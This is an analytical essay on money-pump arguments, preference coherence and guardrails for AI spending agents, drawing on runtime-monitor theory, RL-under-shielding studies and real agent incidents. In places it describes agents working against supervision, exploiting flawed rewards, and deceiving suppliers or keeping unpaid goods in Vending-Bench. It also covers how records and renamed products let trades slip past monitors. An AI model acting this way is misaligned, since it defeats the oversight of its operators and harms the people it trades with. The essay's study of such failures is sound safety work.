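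That leaves money-pump arguments, which aren't theorems because they need assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley's main target is the argument for completeness. An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap*, where it prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course, and still has none when the holiday is extended to seven days. If Kay were indifferent, the extra day would make her prefer the holiday.

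An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money. Suppose it has no preference between plan A and a very different plan D, and adding or subtracting a dollar from either wouldn't give it one. It may swap A for D at no charge and later pay $1 to swap back, but its preferences don't require it to. If it follows Thornley's rule, it won't accept A less a dollar after giving up A. Refusing is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A less a dollar to D.

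Thornley argues that the rule never makes such an agent act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the rule did. The agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y, so the agent must choose Z even though it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. It therefore prefers X to both remaining options, and if it had foreseen this choice, it would have taken X.

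With cyclic preferences, the proof fails at the step that uses transitivity. In the running example, X is A, Y is C and Z is B. The agent prefers A to C and C to B, but it also prefers B to A, so it had a reason to give up A for B. Now that it holds B, the rule makes it refuse C, even though it prefers C to B.

If Thornley is right about completeness, other arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* are undermined too. Its argument for transitivity relies on completeness, and its arguments for independence and continuity rely on both completeness and transitivity. The money pump against cyclic strict preferences doesn't rely on completeness, so it is unaffected.

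One reply is that an agent that has preferential gaps but remembers its trades may behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped A for D, it refuses A minus a dollar, just as an agent that preferred D would. The prediction about AI concerns only behaviour, so this resemblance might be enough to support it. Thornley answers that giving up A for D shows only that the agent didn't strictly prefer A, not how it would choose between the two on another occasion. The rule also settles gaps one at a time, and only when the agent is offered trades arranged like a money pump.

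Critics add that the policy has drawbacks, since the agent must remember what it turned down and foresee what is coming. They also say that an agent with one gap is barely distinguishable from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley grants this, but an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently and still avoid dominated strategies. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from a successful money pump. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C, has intransitive preferences but no cycle.

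The loop rule guarantees even less. With this rule, whether the composite switches from C to A depends on whether it has held A before, so no fixed ranking of the plans describes its choices.

### Acting against a preference

If the model with the cycle followed Thornley's rule by itself, it would have to refuse C while preferring it. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan when one would choose differently if one hadn't adopted it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent deliberates in whatever way serves it best overall, even if that sometimes means not picking the best action available at the moment.

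In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would receive the money before it was time to drink. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that you should drink the toxin, although by then drinking gains you nothing. Many people find this consequence of their view hard to accept.

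Gustafsson objects that the descriptions of the options already include everything the agent cares about, so if the agent prefers C all things considered, it has no reason left to refuse C. The plan made sense when the agent adopted it, because the alternative was to lose money, but at the later choice the alternative is C, which the agent prefers.

This objection rests on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. A rule with memory violates this principle by design. Suppose two agents hold C, have the same money and face the same offers, but only one used to hold A. The loop rule stops that agent from buying A but lets the other buy it. On Gustafsson's view, the money already spent is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect either agent's choice.

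The objection is weaker against an agent that merely has gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson discusses a "Conservative Approach", on which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. This never requires the agent to act against a preference. Gustafsson also sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan, which is a good reply to anyone who says that rationality requires following it. But Thornley asks what AI systems will do, and for that it is enough that an agent can avoid the loss without frustrating any of its preferences.

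### When someone else does the binding

Jon Elster doubted that people can choose against their preferences, because he took preferring one thing to another to mean choosing it when offered both. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, describes Elster's alternative, which is to act now so that fewer options remain later. Ulysses did this by having his crew tie him to the mast. Verbeek's example is a modern Ulysses who expects his friends to tempt him into a bar and could take another route home.

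An outside rule is like the rope. The model still prefers A to C and still proposes the switch, but the rule blocks the payment. Nobody has chosen against a preference, so the objection to resolute choice doesn't apply.

Gustafsson also objects to a "Constraint Approach", on which adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. One objection is that people plainly can depart from their plans. An AI agent, however, can't make a payment that the payment system refuses. Another is that binding oneself is an extra option that the original money pump doesn't include, and a seller could price that option too high to be worth taking. An operator who installs the rule before any seller appears avoids that cost, but Gustafsson is right that binding replaces the decision problem with a different one.

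McClennen (1993) complains in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that standard theory lets people treat a rule only as a "maxim", not as a real constraint on choice, and so leaves them with second-best outcomes. Code that checks payments is a real constraint whatever theory of choice the model follows. Andreou suggests in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if resoluteness is rational, such devices, which use up resources, may be needed only when agents are irrationally irresolute. Knowing this would hardly help a principal, who can inspect the code more easily than the model's resolve.

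Odysseus bound himself for his own sake, but the model might not agree to the loop rule. Suppose it could choose in advance between one full lap of the pump, which leaves it with A and $3 spent, and the loop rule, which leaves it with C and $2 spent. It would choose the lap, because it is willing to pay $1 to go from C to A, as it does in the third trade. But it would accept Thornley's rule, which leaves it with B and $1 spent, because it prefers that to A with $3 spent.

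The case for the loop rule therefore has to come from the principal. In Verbeek's account, Ulysses decides in advance because he doesn't trust his later preferences to reflect what the options are really worth. A principal can distrust a model in the same way. The $2 already spent may be a sunk cost, but the record of how the agent spent it is evidence about the model's judgment. If the next trade would complete a losing loop, the model has misjudged at least one of the switches and may be misjudging this one.

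### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a program can enforce by watching another system run and stopping it just before a violation. Such a monitor has the history so far, but it doesn't know what the system will do later or might have done instead. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
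- Once a run has become unacceptable, nothing that happens later makes it acceptable.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies *safety properties*. "No loop closed at a loss" is one of them. Let hₜ be what the agent holds after trade t, and sₜ its net spending on trades up to that point. A run is unacceptable if, for some earlier point i,

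hₜ = hᵢ and sₜ > sᵢ.

The violation happens at trade t, and later trades can't undo it. To prevent it, the monitor stores the lowest net spending at which the agent has held each plan, and compares the new total with that number before releasing a payment. The rule also blocks the first payment demanded in the upfront money pump, because paying $1 to stay with A is a one-step losing loop.

"Every loss is eventually made good" is not a safety property, because a later trade might still repair the record, however bad it looks. Neither is "the agent ends up with the best plan". In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a service provider from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't guarantee the service, because the provider may stop. Similarly, a monitor can prevent the agent from returning to A but can't make the model propose B.

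A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. It needs enough memory, protection from tampering, and the power to prevent the violation. Schneider's example of a property that a monitor lacks the power to enforce is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, since no monitor can stop the clock. The same problem can arise with phone plans. If C is a trial that reverts to A after a month, the agent returns to A with $2 less and there is no trade to block, so the monitor would have had to refuse the earlier trade for C.

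*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to language-model agents whose actions, such as payments, can't be reversed. A gate that must decide before each action and never interfere with acceptable behaviour can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories its memory can recognize. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which needs a separate counter for every recipient and day.

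According to Ray, a program can also work out in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything, provided the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. No program can do this in general for rules that use two counters that can also go down. The loop rule compares one running total with another, so the first result doesn't cover it. A cruder rule that bans every return to an earlier plan should be covered, because it needs only a mark beside each plan.

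Blocking an action can also change what an agent does next. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent did the same 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small language model to judge its actions. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 tasks, and only with the gate in 22. The gate's judgments were imperfect, unlike the exact comparison in the loop rule. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate a rule's effect just by counting the trades in old logs that it would have blocked.

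### Records across sessions, accounts and sellers

The monitor's record also has to be complete. Suppose the record resets with every conversation or every mandate, and the seller makes two offers per session. The agent goes from A to B to C in the first session, from C to A to B in the second, and from B to C to A in the third. It has spent $6 and is back at A, yet no single session contains a loop. Under Thornley's rule, the agent can make only one switch per session, so completing the loop takes three sessions and costs $3. AP2's budget condition counts payments under a single mandate, so an operator who wanted either rule would need a record that outlasts the mandate.

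The same problem arises if the agent pays for each switch with a different card, because no card issuer has a record of the whole loop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor on one card that receives statements from the others can block the return to A if the agent pays for it with that card. If the agent uses another card, the monitor can only report the loss. The record must also include free swaps, since they too change what the agent holds.

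Three honest sellers who don't know about one another could cause the loss by each offering one of the switches. None of them would have the full history, so the principal's side has to keep the record.

A seller could also get around the loop rule by selling plan A under a new name. The monitor must be told whether two products are the same, and Ray's guarantees hold only if such inputs are correct. With an endless supply of slightly different plans, a seller could keep the agent paying without closing a loop. Thornley's rule would block the renamed plan, provided the agent prefers the original plan with more money left to the renamed one with less. But to apply that rule from outside, the operator must know how the model compares each new offer with everything it has given up, and current models' comparisons can change when an option's label changes.

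A loop that loses money can still be worthwhile. A principal might pay $1 to switch from A to C for a month abroad, and another $1 to switch back. The loop rule would block the switch back, because the record doesn't show that the month of roaming was worth more than $2. Instead of refusing such trades, the operator could send them to the principal for approval. The request should list the whole loop and its total cost.

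## Whether training corrects a model whose bad trades are blocked

Blocking a bad trade doesn't change the model that proposed it, but training might. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high numerical reward, so a cycle of trades that loses money could disappear without anyone noticing it. This would be one form of Grace's second route to coherence, through the processes that produce the agent. It works only if the reward still reflects the losses after the rules have acted.

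### The reward for a trade that never happens

Suppose a developer trains the model in a simulated market and rewards each step by the change in the principal's total, which is the plan's value plus the money left. The switch from A to B earns +1, the switches from B to C and from C to A earn −2 each, and declining an offer earns 0. Without any rule, training favours the first switch and discourages the other two, so the cycle should disappear.

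Now add an approver that uses the correct valuation and refuses both bad switches. If the model holds B and proposes switching to C, nothing happens and the reward is 0. If it declines, the reward is also 0. Let q be the probability that the model proposes this switch, r₁ the reward for proposing it and r₀ the reward for declining. Ignoring later steps, the expected reward is qr₁ + (1 − q)r₀. Many training methods adjust a number θ inside the model that determines q, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

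slope = q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀).

Without a rule, r₁ − r₀ is −2, so training lowers q. With the approver, the difference is 0, so it doesn't push q up or down. If each refusal carries a penalty of p, the difference is −p, and training again lowers q.

The type of rule therefore determines how much training pressure reaches the model. The table assumes that the agent starts with A, that the seller keeps offering the next switch, and that refusals cost nothing.

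| Rule | Losses that reach the reward | Bad switches that training discourages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2 on B to C, $2 on C to A | Both |
| At most $10 in total | The same, until the cap stops further trades | Both |
| No switch from C to A | $2 on B to C | B to C |
| No switch from B to C | None | Neither |
| Approval against the correct valuation | None | Neither |

Under the $10 cap, the model makes each of the two bad switches three times before the money runs out, so the reward includes six losses of $2. The ban on leaving B is the best of the three guardrails for the principal, but it leaves the whole cycle in place because the model never makes the bad switches and the reward never includes their losses. The ban on switching from C to A is worse for the principal, but it still allows the losing switch from B to C, which training can correct. Once the model no longer prefers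 C to B, it has no cycle, although it still wrongly prefers A to C.

This argument holds only if the reward counts money. If the reward measured only whether the customer ended up with a phone plan, the model could lose $3 a lap in training, with no rule blocking its trades, and never be corrected. The preference can also change even where the last column shows zero. The same weights produce all of a model's choices, so what it learns from trades that go through may carry over to trades that don't.

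Refusals usually delay the agent. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured this delay with a simple planner that didn't know the rules, and found a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. The delay affects training only if the reward favours speed. If training discounts later rewards by 1% a step, two wasted steps before a $1 gain cost about two cents, compared with $2 for the bad trade.

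A developer could add a penalty for blocked trades, but then the model would also learn the rule's mistakes. In the same study, a language-model planner had an average of 4.6 calls refused per ordinary run, compared with 2.4 per run containing an attack. Likewise, if the rule banned switching from A to B, the penalty would train the model not to make the only switch worth making.

### Learning objectives that ignore a rule and objectives that adapt to it

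Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what different learning algorithms do when something outside them changes their actions. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds one item:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the learner's policy is π.

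They call π the virtual policy and the behaviour that actually results the empirical policy. A spending rule is a simple P_A that turns every forbidden purchase into no purchase. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who inspects a model before letting it act.

In an ordinary decision process, the standard learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove four propositions that show how they differ once P_A intervenes:

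1. *Reward maximization* looks for the policy that earns the most reward in practice. A policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the modification in place.
2. *Bellman optimality* gives each action a value Q(s, a), equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the optimal policy for a world without the modification.
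3. *Virtual policy value* replaces the best next action with the one that the learner's own policy would choose. It has the same solution as Bellman optimality.
4. *Empirical policy value* uses the next action that actually takes effect. The values it gives are the true values of continuing with the empirical policy. The learner therefore allows for later modifications, but it chooses its current action as if nothing would change it.

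The fourth objective sometimes has no solution. Each objective corresponds to a well-known algorithm. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that score well, maximize reward. Q-learning corresponds to Bellman optimality, and the virtual and empirical versions of Sarsa correspond to the other two objectives.

For the money pump, a learner that ignores the rule is better. It learns the policy that would be optimal without the rule, which excludes the cycle of trades because the cycle loses money. A reward maximizer behind a permanent ban can stay disposed to make those trades, because blocked trades don't affect its reward.

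The proof that Q-learning reaches the right values, however, assumes that every action takes effect infinitely often in every state, and under a permanent ban the forbidden action never takes effect. Langlois and Everitt point out that adding random exploration to the policy doesn't guarantee that every action takes effect, since the modification can stop the random actions too. If the rule blocks every bad switch, Q-learning's estimate of the switch's value stays where it started. If the rule let one in twenty through, Q-learning would eventually learn that the switch loses $2, while a reward maximizer would face an average loss of only 10 cents per proposal, a much weaker reason to stop.

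The experiments matched the theory. In one, a learner chose between a simulated task and a real one, but was randomly sent to the other task 10% of the time. Doing the task properly gave a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gave 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the real task, a supervisor checked the policy and aborted the task if it found exploitation, with a penalty of 3.

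In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit it, and the supervisor stopped them. The payoffs imply an average of −2.6 per episode, whereas honest work on the real task would have averaged 1.8. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task instead, for an implied average of 0.6.

In another experiment, a learner crossing a grid could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but random moves would then often replace the ones it chose.

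| Learner | Allows for outside changes to its actions | Drinks the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Only at later steps | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Avoiding the whisky is sensible, but across the experiments some of the learners that allowed for outside changes also learned to work against the supervision. Langlois and Everitt therefore consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable in the supervised task, despite their low scores, because their failures make the flawed reward obvious. Similarly, a spending model that keeps proposing forbidden trades is useful because it leaves a log of blocked trades that an operator can act on.

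In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator, and that a small change to Sarsa gives the same result. Langlois and Everitt later extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any modification of actions. They also reject an earlier explanation, that the result depends on whether an algorithm learns from the actions of its own current policy. Virtual Sarsa learns this way and Q-learning doesn't, but both ignore the modification.

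### Training with the filter as part of the world

Robotics researchers often treat a safety filter as part of the environment and let the learner find out what works with the filter in place. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this can be done without loss of performance. Their ideal filter φ changes an action only if it is unsafe. The learner's reward is r(s, φ(s, a)), the reward for the action the filter outputs. If the learner finds the best policy for this filtered environment, and the same filter stays on in use, the policy and filter together perform as well as the best policy that is safe by itself. On standard simulated tasks, they recorded no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners.

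The theorem concerns the composite and guarantees nothing about the model alone. In the filtered world, an unsafe action has exactly the same value as the safe action that replaces it:

Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a)).

An optimal policy may propose unsafe actions all the time, because the difference between proposing and declining them is still zero when later steps are included.

Some robots, though, learn to avoid triggering the filter even without a penalty. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trained robot policies with the same filter they would have in use, and the policies learned to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) likewise adds no safety term to the task reward, and relies on the filter's effect on the robot's path to let the policy adapt. An override sends a robot somewhere it wasn't heading, which can slow down its task. A refused payment usually leaves a shopping agent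 with the same plan and the same money, so it creates much less of this pressure to adapt.

The developer also has to decide which action to credit when a filter intervenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes two options: training can punish the action the learner proposed, or give that action the reward earned by its safe replacement. With the second option, the final policy is likely to include unsafe proposals. Punishment doesn't guarantee that they disappear either, so the filter has to stay on in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the value estimator learn from the executed action, not only from the proposed one. This gives accurate values for what happened, but no information about what a blocked trade would have cost.

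### Removing the shield after training

The most direct test is to train one agent with a shield and another without, then run both unshielded. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake towards apples of its own colour and can win by collecting them all or by cutting off the other snake. At every crossing, the shield estimated the risk that each direction would soon lead to a collision and blocked any direction whose risk exceeded a threshold. If every direction exceeded it, the shield allowed the safest one.

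The researchers also tested a remedy: "informed" shields that deducted 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty the agent received for losing a game. They trained a small neural network for 270,000 steps in each of four settings, using rewards that encouraged risk-taking. Each network then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
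| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on during play, the training method hardly mattered. Without it, the agent that had trained unshielded won 172 more games than the agent that had trained with an ordinary shield. The 100-point penalty closed less than half of this gap. The table compares one trained policy per setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

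Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have come too early. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, but the informed shield deducted points for moves that might lead to a crash several steps later. This may have made the actual danger harder to learn. Another likely reason is that the shielded agents had little practice escaping dangerous positions, because the shield often kept them from entering such positions.

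In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got a much better result when they removed the shield during training than when they removed it afterwards. Their agents moved around small grids without knowing exactly where they were or where the hazards were. The six tasks included reaching a goal without hitting obstacles and crossing a grid without running out of fuel. In two of the settings, the agent learned with a shield for 1,000 episodes, and then the researchers either switched the shield off at once or gradually lowered the probability that it would act from 1 to 0.

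The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks, for runs of 5,000 episodes. An episode could contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield faded gradually also kept earning about as much reward as agents that still had one. This differs from the Snake result partly because Carr's agents kept learning. While the shield faded, some of the forbidden actions took effect and the agent received the actual negative reward. The Snake agents played without a shield only in test games, which didn't train them.

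That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the sudden switch-off setting also kept learning. They had far more violations than those in the gradual setting and still ended up with 100 times as many. Occasional penalties may be easier to learn from when most episodes still go well. The studies also used different tasks and learning algorithms, so they don't isolate one cause.

A developer could copy the gradual method with simulated money. The rule would refuse every bad switch at first and fewer as training continued. Proposing the switch from B to C would reduce the model's reward by an average of 20 cents when the rule refused 90% of bad switches, and by the full $2 when it refused none. The principal would lose nothing, because the rule on real purchases would stay in place during training.

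Both studies are from 2022 and used networks far smaller than a current language model. Research on shields still mostly uses small-scale settings. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) demonstrate their software on two small grid worlds. They attribute the limited use of shields partly to the effort of building a formal model of each environment. They compare training with and without a shield, but don't test the shielded agents after removing it.

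### Language-model agents

No published study appears to have trained a language-model agent with spending rules in place and then tested its choices without them. The closest studies either train agents on other kinds of failure or add rules to agents without training them.

Several of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. Langlois and Everitt didn't analyse GRPO, but it scores the results that attempts actually achieve, so it seems closer to reward maximization than to Q-learning, and I would expect it to adapt to a rule rather than ignore it.

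In its standard form, GRPO gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

(rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose eight attempts at an errand all end with plan B, but four of them included a refused proposal to switch to C. If refusals carry no penalty, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If each refusal carries a one-cent penalty, the four attempts without a refusal get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, the same as with a $2 penalty. But if the attempts also differ by several dollars in the prices they found, a one-cent penalty has almost no effect.

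Some developers already penalize failed tool calls. The coding agent in *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) earns part of its reward from the share of its tool calls that succeed. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims, with graded penalties for malformed calls, failed calls and repeated errors. It reports smoother training than with a coarser penalty. These penalties are mostly for calls that don't work, not for calls that a rule forbids. But if a payment system returned its refusals as errors, the same kind of reward would discourage forbidden purchases.

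Other work trains agents to respect limits. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses GRPO to teach agents when to check a step, go ahead or refuse, though the model itself does the refusing. *SiLR* (2026) combines a check on an agent's proposed tool calls with a process reward, which rewards intermediate steps. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a model with about 7 billion parameters acted as a family doctor in a simulation and could choose only from actions the environment permitted. Adding explicit constraints to its training reduced the rate of missed referrals only from 83.6% to 82.1%.

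Training under a limit can also teach a model to go right up to the limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a policy to cross a grid while keeping certain costs, such as stepping on lava, below a threshold. The weight on each cost adjusted during training, which let the costs rise towards the threshold. Similarly, a shopping model rewarded for staying under a $10 cap, but not for spending less within it, would have no reason to avoid losing $9 in three laps of the money pump.

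Most systems for controlling language-model agents do not change the model's weights. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) plans around a budget while the agent works, and argues against training budget awareness into the model because the quality and reliability of tools can change after training. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gives the agent a running account of its remaining budget. *MENTOR* (2026) can lower the probability of a forbidden tool call while the model is still writing it, so the model may never propose the call.

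A model can still adapt within a task. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked every tool call by five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, against a formal policy. Each model carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When a refusal named the violated rule and included a hint, the models repeated blocked calls less often than after a bare refusal, and four of the five completed more tasks. This improvement comes from text in the conversation, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation without that text.

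*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) retrains the guard, using tool calls from an agent that doesn't know the policy. The system finds the violations that the guard missed and the harmless calls that it blocked, and trains the guard on them. The guard gets better at stopping bad calls, but the agent that proposes them doesn't change.

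## What operators change after an agent loses money

When rules block a model's bad trades, there can be little left for training to correct, but an operator who has just lost money can respond in other ways. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What changes | Who can change it | Time needed | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Operator, software maintainer or payment company | Hours to days | They also block some good trades |
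| Instructions | Operator | Minutes to write, longer to test | The model may not follow them |
| Workflow: tools, records, required steps | Operator | Days to weeks | Slower service |
| Choice of model | Operator, from what developers offer | Hours to switch, longer to test | The new model has different faults |
| Training | Developer, or an operator who can fine-tune the model | Weeks or more | Expensive, and may change other behaviour |

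Developers control the last row and much of the one above it. In *OpenAI Codex Is Retiring the Last Model that Behaves Like an Assistant*, Schmalbach (2026), a software developer who relied on GPT-5.5, quotes a notice in OpenAI's coding tool that the model would retire on 14 October 2026 and that users had to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol. Schmalbach saw it about three weeks before that date. A spending cap in a payment system would still apply after such a switch, but instructions written to correct the old model's habits might not suit the new one.

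### Sixty-three budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents ran up unintended bills, mainly for calls to language models. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent software projects between 2023 and April 2026 for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered some kind of budget limit or had a reported overrun. Another 47 entries record related problems, such as users asking for a spending limit that didn't exist. A second person classified the entries independently and agreed with the original classification 89% of the time.

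Khan used search words to find overruns, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are. In a separate check of 20 popular projects chosen without those words, 12 had qualifying reports, though only one person classified the reports.

Across all 110 entries, the most common cause was an agent repeatedly retrying a failed step (27 entries), followed by poor tracking of costs (22). Others included inputs that kept growing (13), missing spending limits (12), helper agents that overspent a shared budget (11) and settings that the software silently dropped (6). These counts are approximate because the two raters agreed only moderately on causes. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss. Another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

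None of these causes is a preference cycle. An agent with consistent preferences can still get stuck in a retry loop, where it keeps paying and gets nothing, as it would in a money pump. Suppose it values a finished task at $1 and gives the next attempt a 10% chance of success. The attempt then seems worth 10 cents, so the agent will pay 5 cents for it. If it makes the mistake of never lowering the 10% after a failure, it will keep paying indefinitely.

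The remedies Khan describes are caps, counters and payment gateways outside the model. When maintainers fixed a fault, they often did so quickly. They fixed the $235 loop two days after it was reported, and fixed two other faults the day they were reported. But Khan found no case where a fix arrived before at least one user had lost money. Khan labelled 27 of the 110 entries as fixed bugs and 55 as unfixed ones. One problem stayed open for more than 13 months. In another case, a maintainer declined to shorten an agent's growing record of its work because that could introduce errors nobody would notice.

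This is weaker evidence about coherence pressure than it first appears. Most people who maintain agent software can't retrain the models it uses, and a model developer's improvements might never appear in these trackers. Several of the faults were also in the constraint layer, so a maintainer who adds a missing limit is repairing the part that failed rather than compensating for a fault in the model.

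### Anthropic's shop

An operator that can also train the model is a better test. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees.

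The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes that were then priced below what it had paid. Customers talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some items away. It also missed easy gains. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

The metal cube sales come closest to a money pump. A shop that buys a cube and then sells it for less ends up with the same stock as before and less money. A rule against completing a cycle of trades at a loss would have blocked these sales, but also sensible clearance sales. Claudius seems to have lost money because it lacked information, since it quoted prices without researching them. An agent with cyclic preferences would make the same trades even if it knew the costs.

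The discounts look more like inconsistent preferences. After an employee questioned them, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. A persistent customer could profit from that, but the agent was changing its mind under pressure, not following a stable cycle of preferences.

Anthropic proposed better prompts and business tools in the near term. For the longer term, it suggested reinforcement learning that would reward sound business decisions and discourage sales at a loss. A December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools, but didn't train a model specially for shopkeeping. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, research prices with a web browser and collect payment before ordering, though it still had to go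 through a human to buy anything.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a product request. Quoted prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic.

The operators also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also gave up revenue. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have improved in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

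These reports can't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the newer models. Anthropic changed both over the same months and says there was no clean break between the phases. Better prompts also helped reduce discounts, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. So when Anthropic credits the procedures, it is relying on its judgment rather than a controlled comparison.

In simulations, changing only the model can make a large difference to earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares models that each started with $500 and ran a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over six runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. But Opus 5.5 earned 17% less than the older Opus 5, so a newer version may not fix the problem. The three newest models in the comparison all deceived suppliers,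 and GPT-6 Sol, which came second overall, kept goods it hadn't paid for. An operator who switched to it for higher profits would probably also need new rules.

Anthropic could have trained Claudius for the job but started with prompts, tools, procedures and general-purpose models. This is only modest evidence that repairs begin outside the model, because the losses from one small shop could hardly justify a special training run, and the project was partly meant to test ordinary models.

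### Forgetting and deception

Andon Labs also gave a Gemini-based agent $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in roughly its first month the café spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700. Some of the spending was for setup, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders because they had dropped out of the text the model could process at once. If so, the obvious fix would be to keep a stock list outside the model.

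People also deliberately misled Claudius. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive, and Claudius became confused and announced that a member of staff had won the chief executive's job itself. Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

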